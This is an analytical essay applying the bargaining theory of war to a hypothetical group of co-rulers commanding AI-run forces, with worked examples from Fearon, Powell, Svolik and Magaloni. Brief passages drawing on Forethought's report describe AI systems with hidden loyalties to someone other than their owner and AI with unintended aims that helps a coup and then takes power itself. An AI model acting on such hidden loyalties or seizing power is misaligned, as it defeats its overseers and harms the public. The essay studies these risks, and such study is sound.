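# Why a Few AI-Empowered Co-Rulers Might Fight: The Bargaining Theory of Conflict

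## The puzzle of costly fighting and the group it is applied to

The bargaining theory of war is a body of work in political science about why people fight when fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. It treats war and negotiated settlement as two ways of dividing the same thing, except that war leaves less to divide. To explain a war, one therefore has to explain why the parties failed to settle, and pointing to a quarrel or to greed is not enough. Political scientists developed the theory for states, but it can also be applied to a handful of people who rule a country together and whose AI systems have taken over the work that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to do. No such group exists yet, so anything the theory implies about it is inference, however solid the mathematics.

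Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, traces the idea to Thomas Schelling's 1960 remark that "most conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations", and compares the problem to one that economists know from strikes. A strike costs both the firm and the workers money, so it is puzzling that they don't sign the eventual contract beforehand. Students of war used to ask mostly what the winner had hoped to gain. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how that changed from the mid-1990s, so that widely used textbooks now treat war as a failure of bargaining. The older view lost ground partly because scholars began to look at all the pairs of states that could have fought, not only those that did, and found that war was rare, even between states with real conflicts of interest.

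Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave the standard statement of the puzzle that wars recur even though they are costly. Leaders may be irrational and neglect the costs, they may be rational but leave soldiers and citizens to bear them, or they may be rational, count every cost, and still fight. Fearon considered only the third explanation. He thought the others mattered too, but argued that nobody can tell how much irrationality explains without first knowing what rational leaders would do.

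His central observation is that, whatever terms a war ends on, both sides would have done better to agree to those terms at the start and avoid the losses from fighting. That holds even if the losses are small, and even if the winner thinks the victory was worth them. Both sides know this before the war starts, so the puzzle is what stops them from agreeing.

Fearon argues that having nobody to stop a fight removes an obstacle to violence but does not give anyone a reason for it. If force is a wasteful way to reach a division that the parties could agree on by talking, their freedom to use force does not explain why they use it. He was responding to Kenneth Waltz's work on international politics, which explained the recurrence of war roughly by the absence of anyone to prevent it. Waltz's explanation seems to fit a group of rulers with no police above them just as well, and Fearon's objection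 applies there too.

### The bargaining range between two rulers

Take two rulers, A and B, and give everything they jointly control (the prize) a value of 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, the winner takes what is left, and the loser gets nothing, so a fight is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. The notation is from Powell (2006), *War as a Commitment Problem*.

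Let p be 0.6 and d be 0.2. A fight is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. These add up to 0.80 because fighting destroys the other 0.20. A does better than fighting with any share above 0.48, and B does better with any share above 0.32, which leaves A less than 0.68. Every division that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 is therefore better for both than fighting. This set of divisions is the bargaining range. It includes the 60–40 split and many less even-handed ones.

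The same sums for other values of p and d show what each of them does:

| p (A's chance of winning) | d (share destroyed) | Fight is worth to A | Fight is worth to B | Range for A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.588 | 0.392 | 0.588 to 0.608 |

A's strength moves the range along the scale but does not change its width, which always equals d. A ruler with a 90 per cent chance of winning can insist on at least 0.72, but his weaker colleague still does better by conceding that share than by fighting. Lake and Wan make the general point that power affects who does better out of the settlement but does not affect the probability of war.

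Fearon reaches the same result by counting each side's costs separately. Suppose two people can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. The gamble is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any whole-dollar split that gives each at least $31. In symbols, if c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the costs of fighting to A and B, the range for A's share runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>.

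The model also shows that war can't be explained just by someone expecting to profit from it, though this is the most common explanation. Suppose A currently gets only 0.3 and would expect 0.48 from fighting. B can buy him off by raising his share to 0.48. B then keeps 0.52, rather than the 0.32 he would expect from a fight. The difference is the 0.20 that fighting would have destroyed. Powell shows that whenever fighting is costly and both sides know all the facts, the satisfied party prefers to appease the dissatisfied one, however much it has to hand over.

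Powell doubts that this conclusion fits the historical record. As the British government became more certain in 1939 of what Hitler wanted, it became less willing to grant it. Powell still accepts that a bargaining range exists, but he infers that in such cases something other than ignorance keeps the parties from settling within it. He looks for the cause in promises that nobody can rely on.

Fearon's argument that the range exists rests on three conditions. First, there must be a true value of p, even if the parties estimate it differently. Second, the prize must be divisible finely enough that at least one division falls inside the range. Third, the parties must not love risk, meaning that they do not prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to half of it for certain. If they dislike risk, the range is wider and exists even when fighting costs nothing. Fearon doubts that many leaders love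 risk in this sense, with Hitler as a possible exception. That is a little less reassuring for co-rulers, since the four or five people at the top of a country may have got there by taking gambles that others declined.

The cost of fighting, d, might be very small for these rulers, because a sudden strike by machines on one man and his data centres might wreck very little of the country. That would put them in the last row of the table, where the range is only 0.02 wide. In principle that is enough for an agreement, but Fearon suggests that obstacles to agreement are harder to get past when the range is narrow. The cost also counts only losses that the rulers themselves care about. If a fight between them kills a hundred thousand people whose labour neither ruler needs any longer, and neither ruler minds, those deaths add nothing to d.

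The risk of death, however, gives co-rulers more reason to settle. Powell's payoffs leave the loser with nothing, but a defeated co-ruler may well be killed, which most people would consider worse. Suppose, for illustration, that each ruler counts his own death as a loss of 0.5, on a scale where the whole prize is worth 1. A's value for fighting drops from 0.48 to 0.28 (the 0.4 chance of losing, times 0.5, is 0.20), and B's drops from 0.32 to 0.02. Both rulers would now prefer any deal that gives A between 0.28 and 0.98 of the prize to a fight. Leaders who send other people to war seldom risk their own lives so directly, so on this count a fight between co-rulers is more puzzling than a war between presidents.

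### Three reasons a bargain can fail

Fearon allows three reasons why rational parties might fail to settle. One is that a ruler has private information about his own strength or resolve and a reason to misstate it. In the example, suppose A still puts his chance of winning at 0.6, while B, who knows something about his own forces that A does not, puts his at 0.7. A will accept no less than 0.48 and B no less than 0.56, which adds up to 1.04 when there is only 1 to divide. Ignorance alone would not cause the fight, because the two could share what they know. But B wants to be thought strong whether or not he is, and A knows this, so A learns nothing when B claims to be strong. B may also have to keep a real advantage secret if it depends on surprise.

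The next answer does not depend on secrets. In a commitment problem, a deal that everyone prefers to fighting fails because someone will later gain by breaking it. Fearon's illustration is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than face him in a gunfight. With no sheriff in town, neither has reason to believe the other's promise not to shoot. Fearon argues that the same problem arises when one side expects to grow stronger and cannot commit to limiting its demands afterwards, and when the thing the parties are bargaining over is a source of military strength.

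Finally, an indivisible stake is one that can't be split, so only one party can have it. If A must have all or nothing, the only possible divisions are 0 and 1, and neither lies between 0.48 and 0.68. Fearon gives the example of which prince would sit on the throne of Spain, but he doesn't find it fully convincing, because rulers can usually pay each other off or link one dispute to another. Powell goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are a kind of commitment problem.

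None of the three causes makes a fight certain, as Fearon concedes. States always have secrets and never have a sovereign above them, yet most are at peace most of the time. The causes explain how rational parties can come to fight. To say when they will, an analyst must also estimate how fast power is shifting, how much damage a fight would do, and other such quantities.

### Rulers who no longer need anyone

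Co-rulers are the few people who jointly hold power over a country, each commanding their own AI-run forces. No court can rule on their disputes, and no police force can make them comply. Open conflict among them means that one or more of them tries to remove another by force, whether by purge, coup, sabotage or battle.

Actual rulers have never been quite in this position, because they have always needed a constituency, the people whose labour, loyalty or consent keeps them in power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how AI could remove that need. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers often refuse to help with coups, and officials resign or talk to the press. An AI workforce loyal to one person would gradually end that dependence.

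The army matters most. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state presses for robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The soldiers are to follow both the law and his own orders, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. AI officials could carry out surveillance and selective prosecutions that a government now has too few people, or too few willing people, to do. If AI systems do the work of the economy, a general strike loses its force. A ruler who has taken power could also replace the allies who helped him take it.

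A ruler no longer needs an ally who brings only his support once machines can supply the same thing, but he still has to bargain with or fight an ally who has forces of his own. Forethought proposes dividing command of military AI among several officials so that no individual controls enough of it to stage a coup. If that division survived but the rest of the constitution failed, those officials would be something close to a group of co-rulers.

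Forethought envisions AI replacing human workers on a very large scale. If by 2030 AI systems can do human work with no more computation than a human brain uses, it estimates that an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies. Each would work every hour of the year, nearly five times as many hours as an American worker. For physical labour, it cites Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production.

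None of this describes the present. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that its scenarios required AI far more capable than any at the time, able to surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It added that many researchers and industry leaders thought this plausible within five or ten years. AI has advanced quickly since then, so that judgement is not a reliable measure of the capability gap in late 2026. The gap in deployment is easier to judge, because every army, civil service and national economy still depends on people. Closing it would take better models, enormous numbers of robots and governments willing to hand over the work.

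The theory may suit such rulers better than it suits the states for which Fearon built it. He remarks that a more accurate name for his subject would be "rational unitary-actor explanations", because the model treats each state as a single mind. A co-ruler without a constituency is much closer to a single mind than a state is. Scholars also already use the theory beyond wars between states. Lake and Wan include civil wars, insurgencies and terrorism among the conflicts it now helps explain, and Powell finds one of its mechanisms in models of coups and of transitions to democracy. But applying the theory to co-rulers leaves out whatever followers used to do to hold their leaders to a deal.

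### What the model takes for granted

The two-ruler model assumes that rulers weigh costs and chances sensibly. Lake and Wan call doubt about this assumption the major challenge to the theory. The doubt seems more pressing for a group of five co-rulers than for a government. In a government, ministers and staff have at least some chance of talking a leader out of a bad idea, but a co-ruler might have only his own machines to do that.

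The bargaining model assumes a shared prize that all the rulers value on the same scale and can divide between them. But they would also fight with some of what they divide, such as factories, chips and robots. A ruler who accepts a smaller share of these accepts a smaller chance of winning next time, so p, the chance of winning, may depend on the deal it is supposed to determine.

It also assumes that AI obeys its owner, which Forethought gives two reasons to doubt. A system may have a hidden loyalty, meaning that someone secretly built it to serve a person other than its apparent owner. Or it may have aims that nobody intended, in which case it might help a coup succeed and later take power itself.

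Later sections relax some of these assumptions by letting the rulers disagree about p, letting p change over time, adding a third ruler, and allowing for owners who misjudge the loyalty of their AI systems.

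## What followers did for deals among rulers

Dictators and their allies have always made bargains that nobody above them could enforce, and some of those bargains lasted for decades. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, by Boix and Svolik, explains why they are hard to keep. Most dictators don't control enough resources to govern alone, so they recruit allies and promise them a share of the proceeds. An independent authority could hold the dictator to his promise, but it would also limit powers that he and his allies want for themselves, so they do without one. Their power-sharing deal (an agreement on how rulers divide benefits and the means of force) therefore has to depend on what they can do to each other.

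Deals among rulers often break down. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in a 2018 book on dictatorships, attribute 35 per cent of the collapses of authoritarian regimes since 1945 to successful coups, more than to any other cause. Leaders also fall while their regimes survive, as when one general replaces another at the head of a junta. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) cites figures from Svolik (2012) on all changes of leader in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds of these changes broke official rules or established conventions, almost half involved the military, and about a third involved overt violence.

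### How a dictator takes more than his share

Government insiders remove dictators more often than anyone else. *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models how these insiders and the dictator deal with each other. They govern together, but political influence is worth nothing unless a credible threat of violence backs it. The dictator can use his position to take power from his allies. For example, he might replace a general with a cousin or move a ministry's budget into his own office. The allies try to deter him by threatening a coup.

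If the allies could see everything the dictator did, their threat of a coup might be enough to restrain him. But in their summary of the model, Gehlbach and colleagues note that the allies have imperfect information about his actions. He also can't commit himself to leaving their power alone. So some of his attempts to take power from them succeed. Each success weakens their ability to threaten him, and the process can end in one-man rule. Svolik calls the dictatorship "contested" while the allies can still credibly threaten a coup, and "established" once the dictator has taken so much power that they no longer can.

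A hypothetical example shows why the allies don't strike at the first sign of trouble. Suppose they receive 0.5 of the prize if the dictator is honest, but end up with 0.1 if he is quietly taking over and nobody stops him. A coup succeeds half the time and destroys 0.2 of the prize, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to them. If they think there is a 10 per cent chance that he is cheating, waiting is worth 0.46, so they wait. They rebel only when their suspicion passes 25 per cent, so a dictator who moves slowly enough to keep it below that level can continue taking over.

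Now suppose the dictator has dismissed a few of his allies' generals, and a coup would succeed only 30 per cent of the time. A coup is then worth 0.24 to the allies, and they won't attempt one until they are 65 per cent sure that he is cheating. Once the chance of success has fallen to 10 per cent, a coup is worth 0.08, which is less than the 0.1 he will leave them anyway, so they will not rebel even if he cheats openly. The contested dictatorship has become an established one, even though the allies never made a mistake.

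### Why parties and councils helped

Most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one political party. Their purpose isn't obvious, since a dictator who can break a promise to his allies can presumably also ignore a legislature or a party.

Boix and Svolik think a ruling council is useful because it keeps the ruler's allies informed. In their model, a ruler and his supporters must together hold some minimum share of the power in the country. If he holds 35 per cent and needs 60, he recruits local notables who hold another 25 and promises to pay them in proportion to their power. He has money to pay them in a good year but not in a crisis. He knows which kind of year it is, but his allies may not, so he can falsely claim a crisis and keep everything. They also can't tell an honest ruler in a real crisis from one who is cheating them. A council that meets regularly under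 known rules lets the allies see more of the accounts and notice if the ruler breaks the rules.

But information is useful only to allies who can act on it, and an ally who rebels alone is finished. Boix and Svolik therefore model rebellion as a gamble on what the others will do. Each ally has a slightly different private impression of how well a challenger would pay. An ally who is just undecided treats every possible turnout as equally likely, so if half of the allies must join for the rebellion to succeed, he gives it an even chance. From their payoffs it follows that allies rebel when the challenger's offer exceeds

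(proportion of allies needed) × (what the ruler pays an ally + the punishment for a failed rebellion).

Suppose the ruler pays each ally 1 and inflicts a loss of 1 on failed rebels. If a rebellion needs half the allies, a challenger has to offer more than 1 while the ruler keeps his word. If the ruler cheats and pays nothing, an offer above 0.5 is enough, so cheating is dangerous. If he grows so strong that a rebellion needs 90 per cent of the allies, the two figures rise to 1.8 and 0.9. He can then cheat and be nearly as safe as he was when he kept his word and a rebellion needed only half.

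This is why Boix and Svolik expect councils and parties to work only while the threat of rebellion is credible, and rulers to abandon them once power has shifted far enough in the ruler's favour. They test this on data about which dictatorships kept legislatures, using the concentration of a country's exports and the end of the Cold War as stand-ins for shifts in power between ruler and allies. Both affected whether legislatures existed, in the direction the model predicts. They also find that leaders with such institutions stayed in office longer and were less vulnerable to economic downturns. The stand-ins are rough, since nobody can directly measure how many of a dictator's allies would have to turn on him. Boix and Svolik also give histories of the Soviet Politburo and Mexico's ruling party, which add some support, but two cases are limited evidence.

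Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, explains what a party adds. In her model, a potential rival first decides whether to build a subversive organisation, for example by cultivating factions of the army. The dictator then decides whether to offer him concessions, and the rival decides whether to rebel. A rival who has stayed loyal and built no such organisation cannot overthrow the dictator, so the dictator gives him nothing.

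Buying off a strong rival doesn't work either. Call the value of holding office O. The rival's organisation already gives him a fraction f of that value, through the territory or revenue it controls, and a rebellion would win him the whole of it with probability v at a cost of r. He rebels if

(v − f)O > r.

The dictator's concession is not part of this condition, because the rival keeps the money whether or not he rebels. The dictator therefore has no reason to offer a concession, and both weak and strong rivals have reason to plot.

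Magaloni's remedy is to reward supporters with a series of future offices and to have someone other than the dictator make the appointments. If a party that will outlive the dictator controls promotion, an ambitious politician can expect a governorship, then perhaps a ministry, and would lose those prospects by plotting. Institutionalised succession also lets the most senior officials hope to become ruler. Plutarco Elías Calles, who founded what became Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party in 1929, won over the other revolutionary warlords by credibly ruling out his own re-election. The party then changed presidents every six years for close to 70 years, while its leading politicians waited their turn.

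Her evidence covers 4,393 country-years from the world's dictatorships between 1950 and 2000. Half of the military regimes ended within 5 years, and fewer than 10 per cent lasted beyond 10. Among single-party regimes, 95 per cent lasted beyond 10 years, and half had ended after about 30. Regimes in which a dominant party let others run in elections were in between, with close to 75 per cent lasting beyond 10 years and half ending within 20.

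The true gap may be smaller than this suggests. Magaloni also calculates how often each kind of regime turned into another from one year to the next. By that measure, military regimes survived 89.6 per cent of the time and single-party regimes 95.0 per cent. At constant yearly rates, 33 per cent of military regimes and 60 per cent of single-party regimes would survive 10 years, which is a much smaller gap. Her classification may account for some of the difference, since she counts a regime as military only while its head is a serving officer. A general who retired from the army but kept the presidency could therefore look like a regime that had ended. She also doesn't explain where successful parties come from, and some may have lasted because the dictators who built them were already secure.

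The figures on military regimes are the most worrying for co-rulers, because a junta is the closest historical parallel to a few rulers who each command forces. Juntas were the least durable form of dictatorship, even on the more favorable of the two measures. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on coups, likewise reports statistical evidence that military regimes were particularly vulnerable to coups, and that the expected chance of success had a significant effect on whether anyone attempted one.

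### What happens to the threat when machines do the fighting

In all these models, an ally has power because other people follow him. Boix and Svolik's notables have local influence, and they spend part of what the ruler gives them on keeping it. Magaloni's rival has to recruit and arm rebels. If AI systems can police a province and run its economy, the ruler no longer needs the man its people trust. In the example above, the ruler's own share of power rises from 35 per cent to more than the 60 per cent he needs, and he can stop paying his allies. A council would show the notables exactly how he was cheating them, but they could do nothing about it.

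Without followers, parties would also be less able to constrain their leaders. A party can control appointments because it has thousands of members who expect promotion and would resist a leader who took that prospect away. Five co-rulers could agree to rotate the chairmanship every six years, but they would have no rank and file to object if a chairman refused to leave.

Co-rulers would also lose a peaceful way to fight each other. Magaloni argues that elections still restrain a dictator who always wins them, because a disappointed minister can leave, found a party and take voters with him. This is easier than a coup, and the threat of it makes the dictator more generous to the factions of his own party. If votes no longer affected who holds power, a disappointed co-ruler could fight only by force.

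This is bad for allies who have only followers to offer, but less clearly bad for the co-rulers, because each has an army. An automated army can itself be the threat that backs a deal. In some ways it would be a better threat than followers were, because its owner doesn't have to persuade officers to risk their lives or wonder how many will turn up. The problem of who will rebel first, which takes up much of Boix and Svolik's model, disappears within each ruler's own forces but remains between rulers.

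Magaloni's condition can be used for the same purpose. A co-ruler is already strong and doesn't need to conspire to become so. If a rebellion would win him everything with probability 0.4, and he already holds 0.35 of the value of office, he stands to gain 0.05 on average from rebelling. Any harm from rebelling greater than that is enough to deter him. His share is also safer than a concession because it comes from forces he commands, so the others can't simply withdraw it. On this argument, co-rulers could keep a deal as long as each one's share stayed roughly in line with his strength.

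This argument has merit, and it means that rulers without followers need not end up fighting. But human followers discouraged cheating in a way that machines may not. In Boix and Svolik's model, allies become more willing to rebel when the ruler cheats them, because cheating cuts what they receive. The threat of rebellion therefore fell mainly on rulers who broke the deal. An obedient automated army will attack an honest colleague as readily as a cheat if its owner orders it to. This makes all the owner's threats credible, including those that a deal is supposed to rule out. Gehlbach and colleagues also note that a government that relies on its army for repression gives the army the capacity to demand concessions or overthrow it. Replacing soldiers with obedient machines would remove that restraint.

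The argument also requires each ruler to control his own forces. If all five armies run on models from one developer or depend on one chip factory, whoever controls that supplier may be able to disarm the others. A ruler would also be disarmed if his machines were secretly loyal to someone else, and he might learn of it only when he ordered them to fight.

Svolik's dictator wins by gaining power without being noticed. A dictator who wants to control a human army usually has to dismiss people, and they notice. A co-ruler who copies his rivals' methods for directing robots, or adds computing power to his own systems, may leave much less for anyone to see. Followers also provided signals of what a leader could really do. If shifts of power are harder to notice, one co-ruler could turn a contested arrangement into his own established rule faster than a dictator who had to go through the generals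 one by one.

### The common danger from below

Svolik distinguishes between the threat dictators face from the masses and the threat from the elites they rule with. The two threats affect each other. If rulers who fall out are likely to lose everything to a revolution, they have a reason to stick together even if they don't trust each other.

In the two-ruler model of bargaining, this danger increases what the rulers lose by fighting. Suppose that a fight destroys 0.2 of the prize and also gives the population a 25 per cent chance of overthrowing both rulers. Together the rulers can expect to keep 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 of the prize, so they expect to lose 0.4 by fighting. If robot police make an uprising hopeless, the expected loss falls to 0.2 and the bargaining range halves.

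It is hard to say how much this danger stabilised real dictatorships, and some of Magaloni's cases count against the idea that it did. The military regimes of South America's Southern Cone took power to hold off demands for redistribution from below, so they had a common enemy from the start. Burundi's Tutsi rulers refused to share power with the Hutu, who greatly outnumbered them. They faced a clear shared danger, yet the result was a series of short-lived military dictatorships. These governments might have been even less stable without that danger. The polarisation that frightened the officers may also have given them more to quarrel about.

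The masses could also help split a regime. Magaloni observes that low turnout in a dictatorship's elections reveals discontent, which encourages rivals at the top to break away and look for supporters. She argues that dictators want enormous majorities largely to discourage this. A plotter in an automated state would have no crowd to mobilize. So automation removes one thing that held ruling groups together and another that pulled them apart, and the net effect could differ between groups.

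In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue, with some evidence, that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat and concentrate power when elites are. To test this, they estimated the risk of revolutions and coups that leaders had reason to fear but that never took place, using the leader's health among other factors. If the masses no longer threaten anyone, the argument leaves only the pressure to concentrate power, and each co-ruler would want to reduce the power of the others. But the study was about a leader and his subordinates, and it is a guess whether the pattern holds for a group of near-equals.

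Co-rulers might still have a common enemy. A hostile foreign state would give them much the same reason to stay together as a revolutionary movement once did, and so might an AI system that had begun to pursue its own aims. People without jobs can also still riot, and if the machines police them badly, the rulers will again be in danger of a revolt.

### What a fight would cost

The loss of followers used to be a large part of d, the cost of fighting. A civil war killed soldiers and workers whom the winner would have wanted, and it strained the loyalty of the survivors. A winner who relies on machines instead loses equipment, which he can rebuild. The size of that loss depends on how quickly he can rebuild and how patient he is. If next year counts for 95 per cent as much as this year (a discount factor, δ, of 0.95), losing one year of output and then recovering fully lowers the total value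 of ruling by only 5 per cent. If recovery takes five years, with no output in the meantime, the loss is about 23 per cent. Automated factories that can rebuild one another would push d towards the smaller figure.

A cyberattack might destroy nothing. A co-ruler who took over another's systems at night might have the other's data centres, robots and factories working for him the next morning.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. An automated economy would depend on data centres and the power stations that supply them, which are large, fixed, easily damaged targets. Without them, neither the factories nor the police would work. AI may also help design more destructive weapons, and a ruler who is losing might wreck his share of the country rather than let a rival have it.

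Human soldiers limited the damage because they could change sides. In Svolik's figures, about two-thirds of leadership changes broke the rules and about a third involved overt violence, so at least half of the irregular changes took place without it. One plausible reason is that officers wait to see who is winning and then join him, which ends the fight quickly. Machines that obey their owner to the end would have to be destroyed, but if control passes to whoever holds the right credentials, a rival might take them over faster than any garrison would surrender.

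It would be convenient if one direction were simply better for peace, but a higher d has two effects. It widens the bargaining range, which makes agreement easier to reach. It also makes a threat of force less believable, and so lets a cheat go further before anyone acts. The earlier example of the suspicious allies shows both effects if the cost of a coup varies and its chance of success stays at one half:

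| d (share destroyed) | Width of the bargaining range | What a coup is worth to the allies | Suspicion at which they strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.5% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 62.5% |

If fighting would destroy almost nothing, hardly any ruler dares to cheat, but an honest ruler can be overthrown on a rumour. If it would destroy half of everything, honest rulers are safe, but patient ones can get away with a lot of cheating. Nobody can yet estimate how much a fight between co-rulers would destroy, so it is unclear which problem they would face.

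A larger d also lets rulers reach a deal despite greater obstacles from other causes. The two rulers who put their own chances of winning at 0.6 and 0.7 could not settle when d was 0.20. If d rises to 0.25, their minimum demands add up to 0.975, so they can settle even though they disagree as much as before. Likewise, a shift in power or a first-strike advantage makes peace impossible only if it is large compared with d.

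History is little help in estimating d, because every coup and civil war on record depended on people who could refuse, desert or surrender. With AI, d depends on engineering details such as whether attackers can capture data centres intact, how many sites the economy depends on, and what the machines do when their owner is dead. Co-rulers would also have to guess at these details, and they would act on their guesses. A ruler who wrongly believes that he can take his colleague's systems undamaged will act as if fighting would destroy little, and will discover the actual losses afterwards.

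## Private information about strength and resolve

A co-ruler would know how many of his robots work, which of the others' systems he can break into, and how much danger he is prepared to face. The others would have to guess at these things when deciding what to offer him.

Powell describes the decision about how much to offer as a trade-off between risk and return. The other side is more likely to accept a larger offer, but the side making it keeps less. The best offer therefore usually carries some risk of a fight.

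### The safe offer and the cheap one

Suppose A knows whether he is weak, with a 0.4 chance of winning, or strong, with a 0.7 chance, but B doesn't. Fighting destroys 0.2 of the prize, so a fight is worth 0.32 to a weak A and 0.56 to a strong one. B makes one offer, and they fight if A refuses it. Assume A accepts if he would do equally well either way.

Only two offers make sense. If B offers 0.56, A accepts whether he is weak or strong, and B keeps 0.44. If B offers 0.32, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.68, but a strong A fights, and the fight is worth only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to B. An offer in between would give a weak A more than necessary and still not satisfy a strong one.

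If w is the probability that A is weak, the low offer is worth 0.68w + 0.24(1 − w) to B. This is more than 0.44 once w is above about 0.45. At even odds, the low offer is worth 0.46 and has a 50 per cent chance of starting a fight. On average, making it gains B 0.02 and destroys 0.10 of the prize.

If fighting destroys only 0.05, the safe offer rises to 0.665 and leaves B with 0.335. If B instead offers 0.38, he keeps 0.62 if A is weak, but if A is strong they fight and B can expect 0.285. B now prefers the low offer once w, the probability he assigns to A being weak, is above about 0.15, so he may make it even when he thinks it will probably lead to a fight.

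In general, B makes the low offer when

w > d / [d + (p<sub>strong</sub> − p<sub>weak</sub>)(1 − d)].

Here d is what B loses by making the low offer to a strong A, and the other term in the brackets is what he saves by making it to a weak A. B takes fewer risks if he is less uncertain about A. If A's chance of winning were either 0.5 or 0.6, and fighting destroyed 0.2, B would make the low offer only if he thought A was weak with probability above 0.71.

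Low losses from fighting are therefore dangerous even when a bargaining range exists, because they make gambling on a low offer more attractive. If robots could remove a rival without damaging much else, a co-ruler might gamble on weak evidence. The prospect of dying makes the gamble less attractive. If each ruler counts his own death as a loss of 0.5, as in the earlier example, B's threshold in the d = 0.2 case rises from 0.45 to 0.64.

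Resolve can be just as hard to judge as strength. Suppose everyone agrees that A has a 0.6 chance of winning, but only A knows how much he fears death. If he doesn't fear it at all, he will settle for a share of 0.48 or more. If he counts his death as a loss of 0.5, he will accept 0.28. If B ignores the danger to himself, he will offer 0.28 once he thinks A is more likely than not to fear death that much. Counting A's robots would not help B, because it would not show him how much A fears death.

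Private information also limits how well anyone could predict a fight. *War Is in the Error Term*, an article on Fearon's theory, argues that if uncertainty causes wars, explaining a particular war is much like explaining why a tossed coin landed on heads. If B makes the low offer when w is 0.6, a fight follows only if A is strong. An outsider who knew everything that B knew could say only that the chance of a fight was 40 per cent.

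### Why the rulers can't simply tell each other

If A is strong, both rulers would prefer any share for A between 0.56 and 0.76 to a fight. But A can't prevent the fight by telling B it is strong, because a weak A would say the same to get 0.56 instead of 0.32.

Proving strength is more useful than claiming it. If a strong ruler A can let B's inspectors count his forces, he can distinguish himself from a weak ruler, and B then has reason to suspect anyone who refuses inspection. When there are many possible levels of strength, the strongest rulers allow inspection, then the strongest of those who remain do so to avoid being taken for weaker ones, and so on down. Economists call this unravelling. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) explain in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that, under some conditions, the ability to prove private information is enough to make everyone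 reveal all of it.

In the example, though, a strong A gains nothing from proving his strength. B will offer him exactly 0.56, which is what he expects from fighting. All the savings from peace go to B, so even a small cost or risk of inspection would be enough for A to refuse. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies this kind of relationship, in which one party would hold the other to the least it will accept after learning its type. It finds that being able to disclose evidence can leave a party worse off than having no evidence to disclose. For example, if nobody could prove anything, a cautious B might offer a weak A 0.56. Once strong rulers can prove their strength, B can infer from a weak A's silence that he is weak, and A gets 0.32.

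A strong ruler has more reason to accept inspection if he can expect a share of what avoiding a fight preserves. If the two rulers split the 0.20 that fighting would have destroyed, a strong A would get 0.66 by proving his strength. Inspection is therefore more likely to work among rulers who customarily divide gains than where one of them dictates terms.

The problem is harder when a ruler would lose a strength by showing it. DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example, adapted from earlier work on war, in which a country has a weak point in one of two places. Its rival would gain by striking the right place but would lose more by striking the wrong one, so it attacks neither if both are equally likely to be the weak point. Inspectors who came to measure the country's army would also discover the weak point. The country therefore keeps them out, even if it is strong and its rival underestimates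 it, which can lead to a war that inspection would have prevented.

Co-rulers also can't safely show whatever part of their strength depends on secret ways into each other's systems. Suppose A has found a flaw in the software that runs B's robots, and the flaw raises his chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7. If he demonstrates the flaw, B repairs it, A's chance falls back to 0.4, and B offers him only 0.32. If he attacks using the flaw instead, he expects 0.56. He will therefore attack unless B offers him 0.56 without proof, and B can't rely on A's word because a ruler with no such secret could claim to have one. By contrast, A can let B count the robots in a warehouse without making them less useful.

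### When there is no public to watch

Without crowds, elections or defecting officers, co-rulers would have less evidence of each other's strength and fewer ways to send deliberate signals. *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* (Tarar and Leventoğlu 2008) lists signals that scholars have studied, including an opposition party's support for a government's threat and military mobilisation. Co-rulers with no opposition party would lose the first. Calling up reservists takes them away from their jobs, so a leader who isn't serious has some reason not to do it. A robot army could be permanently ready at little extra cost, and then a rival might learn very little from its movements. Co-rulers could still send private diplomatic messages and deliberately run a risk of accidental war.

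The best-known signal relies on audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down. A president who has sworn on television to defend a province may lose the next election if he gives it up. The usual argument is that only a leader who is willing to fight will make such a threat, so foreign governments can infer his resolve from it. If this were right, rulers who answer to no public would be much worse at avoiding fights.

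Tarar and Leventoğlu doubt that audience costs work this way when the parties can divide the prize. A public promise to accept no less than a certain share also forces the other side to offer more, so weak leaders want to make one too. In the example, B would concede up to 0.76 to an A he knew to be strong. If a strong A publicly committed to accepting no less than 0.70 and B believed him, a weak A would make the same commitment and get 0.70 as well. A strong A can distinguish himself from a weak one only by demanding more than 0.76, but B would rather fight than concede that much, even knowing that A is strong.

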